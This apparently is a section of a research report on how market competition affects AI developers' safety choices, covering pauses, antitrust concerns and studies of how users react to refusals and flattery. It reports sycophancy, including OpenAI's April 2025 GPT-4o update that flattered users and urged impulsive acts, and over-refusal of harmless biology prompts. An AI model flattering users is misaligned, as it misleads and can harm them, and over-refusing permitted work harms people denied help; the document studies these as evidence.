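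Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" would give established developers a reason to copy a careful entrant, as Anthropic once was. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, which fits his account, though governments were also asking for frameworks. Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

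### Whether caution cost them customers

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Both companies have a reason to emphasize these losses when they ask for rules that bind everyone.

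OpenAI's rivals had a chance to gain customers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Any customers who moved to Google in those weeks might have done so because the new models were good, and would then have moved without any pause at OpenAI.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had begun trading on 19 November, and a one-day rise in a newly listed stock may have had other causes. A share price also reflects expectations of future profit, not market share. The delay could not have lost Anthropic customers by then, because it affected the first stage of training and the model would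 not have been on sale for months.

How much a company loses by slowing down probably depends on which competitors it fears. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead. He puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so the same delay would erase between an eighth and a quarter of it. An established developer that slows down therefore risks more from its closest rivals than from trailing entrants. If the leaders all slowed down together, most of the risk to each would disappear, as the timing model of Choi and colleagues would also predict.

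### Whether shared rules would shut out newcomers

An agreement among the leading developers to slow down could also protect them from cheaper rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The article cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed US models by September 2026. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that US companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price.

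Safety rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends them to. If tests and audits cost $20m for each new model, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50bn, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100m. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a related complaint about Amodei's proposals. He argued that regulation designed for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep later entrants out.

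OpenAI wants the first industry-wide limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If regulators interpreted that to include monitoring after release, no open-weight model could qualify, however carefully its developer had tested it.

Cooperation between rivals on safety also carries legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to AI Central's article *The "Safety" Cartel*, courts usually ask whether cooperation between competitors is reasonably tied to a legitimate aim and whether the companies designed it to serve their own competitive interests. A sincere concern for safety is no defence if the agreement goes further than safety requires. The article gives the example of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical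 infrastructure. Members get exclusive access to the model, which keeps it from attackers but also from the members' competitors.

Companies have had little official guidance on how competitors may cooperate since the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by the time AI Central wrote. The research group ICLE suggested protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That would help a group of start-ups, but probably not the leading developers, whose agreements would matter most for safety.

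Defenders of common rules can reply that a danger can still be real when the companies warning of it have a commercial motive. Von Thun himself thinks many of the companies' concerns are genuine, and Loke believes the companies have both safety and commercial worries. The break-ins of 2026 also involved the leading developers' own models, so these developers had good reason to be alarmed about more than Chinese competition. Without common rules, each developer has to either accept the disadvantage of being more cautious than its rivals or use a clause that lets it follow the least careful firm.

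Legislation would avoid some of the antitrust difficulty, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with one another. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones. Le Pogam objects that Amodei does not consider who would control the regulators. The established companies could still lobby for rules that suit them, as firms do in other industries.

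How much such rules would protect the leaders depends on what they require. Requiring an expensive audit of every developer would burden small entrants most, unless the government paid for it or exempted them. Amodei has proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. That would instead mainly slow the leading companies, and an entrant six months behind could use the time to catch up.

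## Whether customers reward safer or looser AI

A developer that weakens its safeguards to compete is betting that customers will like the result. Weaker safeguards can give them fewer refusals, a more agreeable chatbot, a lower price or an earlier release. Researchers have measured reactions to refusals and flattery in some detail, but they know much less about price and timing.

### Votes on refusals

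Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena send a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request seems harmful or improper, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the ability or information to answer. The table also includes disclaimers, answers that come with a warning.

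| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won 13% of the time against a normal answer, and ethical refusals won 4%. After controlling for the competing models and answer length, Pasch estimated that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37. He suggests that people accept a machine's limits more readily than they accept being morally judged by it.

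Many visitors had good reason to be annoyed by refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But refusals did little better on the flagged prompts, winning 11% of the time compared with 7% on the others. Even when the prompt concerned illegal activity, they won only 15% of the time.

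The votes probably overstate how much refusals hurt a developer. If every ethical refusal had won as often as a normal answer, the average win rate across all answers would have risen by less than one percentage point, because such refusals were rare. But a model that refused 10% of requests would lose nearly three points. The voters also pay nothing and judge a single answer, and some probably come to find out what the models will refuse.

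Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy could therefore increase the proprietary models' share. This lends some support to Jagadeesan and colleagues' theory that a looser safety limit helps a weaker firm enter. However, votes on a free website are not sales, and some open models come from companies as large as Meta.

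### Better refusals

An entrant may be able to win over customers annoyed by refusals without answering more dangerous requests. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people a harmless or malicious motive for each of eight requests and showed them a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. Participants preferred full answers whatever their motive. Among the refusals, they rated partial compliance highest. It gives general information but leaves out actionable details, and it lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

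The people with malicious motives were role-playing, so the experiment can't show what a real fraudster would settle for. Someone who needs working details would presumably look for them elsewhere, while a novelist might be content with general information. Partial compliance could therefore keep some honest customers without helping attackers much, provided the general information is harmless.

People also dislike refusals that protect the person who asked. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each judged 18 responses. Some responses were correct and some were false, and in most groups the AI sometimes said that it could not answer. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate.

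In this experiment, explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. Participants also did not think that a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer than one that never refused, so admitting ignorance did not increase trust in the system's other answers.

### Whether refused users leave

People can dislike a refusal without leaving because of it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users sent another message in the conversation after a refusal or an answer. Because models write with some randomness, the same model sometimes answers a prompt and sometimes refuses a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare users who got refusals by chance with those who got answers.

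He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven of them, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and for the newer GPT-4.1-mini the estimate was only 0.2 points. In one log, refusals may have prolonged conversations, apparently because persistent users kept repeating the request.

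The study covers only prompts with some sign of risk, and it doesn't follow users after the conversation ends. Someone who gives up on one question may return the next day with another. People can also keep several models for different purposes. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in four popular apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. A strict developer may therefore lose its customers' riskiest requests but keep the rest of their business, and the looser entrant would receive mostly requests that others had refused.

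### Flattery

People often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

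This kind of flattery can harm both the customer and the other person in the argument, but the customer experiences it as good service. The researchers tested 11 commercial and open models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, so established developers' products had the same fault.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to keep talking to. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Since nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other assistants, a franker chatbot could still attract many customers.

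### GPT-4o

OpenAI learned in 2025 that customers' approval could badly mislead it. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. It had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly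 off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to let such concerns block future launches even when user trials went well.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in that trial were more likely to return each day to the version that became the update. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that a safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If the report is right, OpenAI thought its own safety improvements were hurting it commercially.

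Adam Raine's parents make a stronger accusation in their lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep people engaged. They also claim that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Even if the figures are correct, one teenager's use cannot show how the change affected customers in general.

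The argument about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the April update. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 after 451 days as ChatGPT's default, the longest run of any model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested so strongly that OpenAI soon restored access. One comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the removal to "losing a companion". Others called the later models cold and robotic, although the title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, rejects the idea that they had become less empathetic.

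*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o. Others came from people who had built their work around it, and paying customers complained that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose. The protest is evidence that some people valued GPT-4o's manner and others its familiarity. The protesters were not asking for the flattering April version, since OpenAI had withdrawn it more than three months earlier.

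OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because by then only paying customers could select the model. Still, it suggests that most customers either didn't share the protesters' attachment or had got used to the replacement. The people most attached to a companion-like chatbot can put a lot of pressure on a company even if they are a small part of its market. A start-up that served only such people would face much more pressure.

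### What people say they would pay

Surveys and experiments suggest that people will pay for protection against a danger they understand. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to the optimal amount under economic theory, and people who chose the personalised service bid more than that amount. But the label removed all risk of a leak, which no real certificate can do, so people might offer less for a real one.

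Trust seems to bring in customers without raising the price they will accept. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that greater trust in AI raised the odds that a person would pay a monthly fee for an AI service by 52%, but had no significant effect on how much they would pay. That would make it hard for a careful developer to recover its costs by charging a higher price, as Shapiro's theory of reputation requires. It could still profit by attracting more customers at the ordinary price.

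People would pay a median of $8.99 per month for help with work but only $2 for emotional support. If a safeguard such as human review of worrying conversations cost $1 per user per month, it would take about a ninth of what people would pay for work help and half of what they would pay for emotional support. A start-up that sells companionship may therefore have the least money for safeguards that its users badly need.

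All these amounts were stated or bid in a study, and people may behave differently when paying for their own subscriptions. *LifeVal* (2026) compared how much people said they would pay for AI help with various tasks with outside evidence of the tasks' value, such as household spending and the wages of people who do them. The outside measures explained only about 40% of the variation in what people said they would pay. Some of the mismatch is reasonable, since managing one's finances can matter a great deal without costing much. Jin and Leslie's study of Los Angeles restaurants is still better evidence that customers act on safety information, because they could see what people spent.

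How customers respond to the price of AI itself is still largely unknown, and *Demand for LLMs* leaves the question open. A cheaper model is not necessarily less safe, because the saving may come from more efficient computing rather than from cuts to testing or monitoring.

### What businesses buy

Business customers have more reason than consumers to ask about safety, because a leak or a serious error can cost them a lot. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 US decision-makers in 2024 about why they changed models. It reported that 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Buyers evidently think security matters, but these figures can't show that it decides purchases. Managers can name security as a reason even if it didn't affect their choice, and the category combines protecting the buyer's own data with protecting other people.

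Spending records avoid the first problem. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts how many of its US customers pay each AI developer. Some of Ramp's investors also own stakes in these developers. Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures have invested in OpenAI, and ICONIQ and Lightspeed have invested in Anthropic. The table combines figures from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

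| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

In January 2025, one business in 25 had paid Anthropic. Ramp's later update, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, puts Anthropic at 42.4% and OpenAI at 39.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the table because Ramp changed its method in between, which *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, also from Ramp, explains. The data also cover only Ramp's customers, and a firm counts the same whether it spends $20 or $2m.

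Most of Anthropic's gain did not come from firms abandoning OpenAI. In April, 50.6% of businesses paid for some kind of AI, while the two companies' shares added up to 66.7%, so at least 16% of all businesses must have been paying both. OpenAI led among businesses for years, but its four-month head start did not stop customers from buying from a later entrant. Releasing first is less of an advantage when customers can easily add a second supplier, though consumers who have a long history with one chatbot may be harder to win over.

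Anthropic's growth may owe more to Claude's coding ability than to the company's reputation for caution. In *What drives AI adoption?*, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian reported that Anthropic led OpenAI among firms with venture capital (66% to 59%) and in the information sector (63% to 54%). Anthropic had smaller leads in finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. Start-ups and software companies use AI heavily to write code, which is what Claude is best known for. The leads in finance and professional services could reflect concern about security or a preference for Claude's abilities, but the data can't separate the two.

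Alongside the April figures, Kharazian published a list of reasons to be pessimistic about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

The growth at least shows that a developer can be strict in one area and still win customers. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless prompts about biological research, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Few of the businesses in Ramp's data are likely to have noticed, because most companies never ask about biology. Excessive caution loses a developer more business in areas where it has many customers, such as programming.

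### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic gained many consumers in early 2026 after it publicly refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

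These limits protected people other than the customer, so the downloads could mean that consumers reward a company for protecting strangers. But the dispute kept Anthropic in the headlines for days, and many people may have heard of Claude for the first time. Some new users probably wanted to protest against the government or OpenAI. Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, early that month and advertised during the Super Bowl. Downloads of Grok had risen the month before, during the scandal over its sexualised images, so publicity seems to help an app whether the news is about strict limits or loose ones.

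The same week the dispute peaked, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development of dangerous models. This gave customers who followed its safety policy closely a reason to trust it less, but there is no sign of that in the downloads. The dispute was much easier to understand than a change in a long policy document.

Businesses were already signing up with Anthropic quickly before the dispute. Its share in Ramp's data rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, a record at the time, and by 6.2 or 6.3 in March. Some of the March increase may have come from the publicity, but the earlier trend would have produced a large gain without it. A cleaner test would compare sales before and after a developer tightened the safeguards on an otherwise unchanged model.

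### Protection for buyers and protection for others

Safety can help sell AI to businesses when it protects the buyer. A bank has reason to pay for reliable answers and secure handling of its clients' data, and it can demand both in a contract. The spending data don't prove that banks choose suppliers for this reason, but they also give no sign that protecting the buyer reduces sales. An entrant that neglects these precautions risks losing such customers.

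Consumers also value protection when they recognise the danger, as the bids for data security suggest. They judge flattery and false answers less reliably because these feel helpful at the time. A companion app can therefore gain customers by weakening its safety margins, even when this harms those same customers. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but it already had hundreds of millions of users and much to lose. An unknown start-up would have less reason to question such an update if its trial users loved it.

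The evidence on whether customers reward AI for protecting other people is weaker and mostly less encouraging. Visitors to Chatbot Arena rarely preferred a refusal even when the prompt concerned a crime, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred full answers when they had a malicious motive. Neither group was told whom an answer might hurt, so these results don't show that customers would accept harm to strangers in exchange for a better answer. The Pentagon dispute is the best sign that some customers care about such harm, but it also led Anthropic to lose the one customer that had asked for looser limits.
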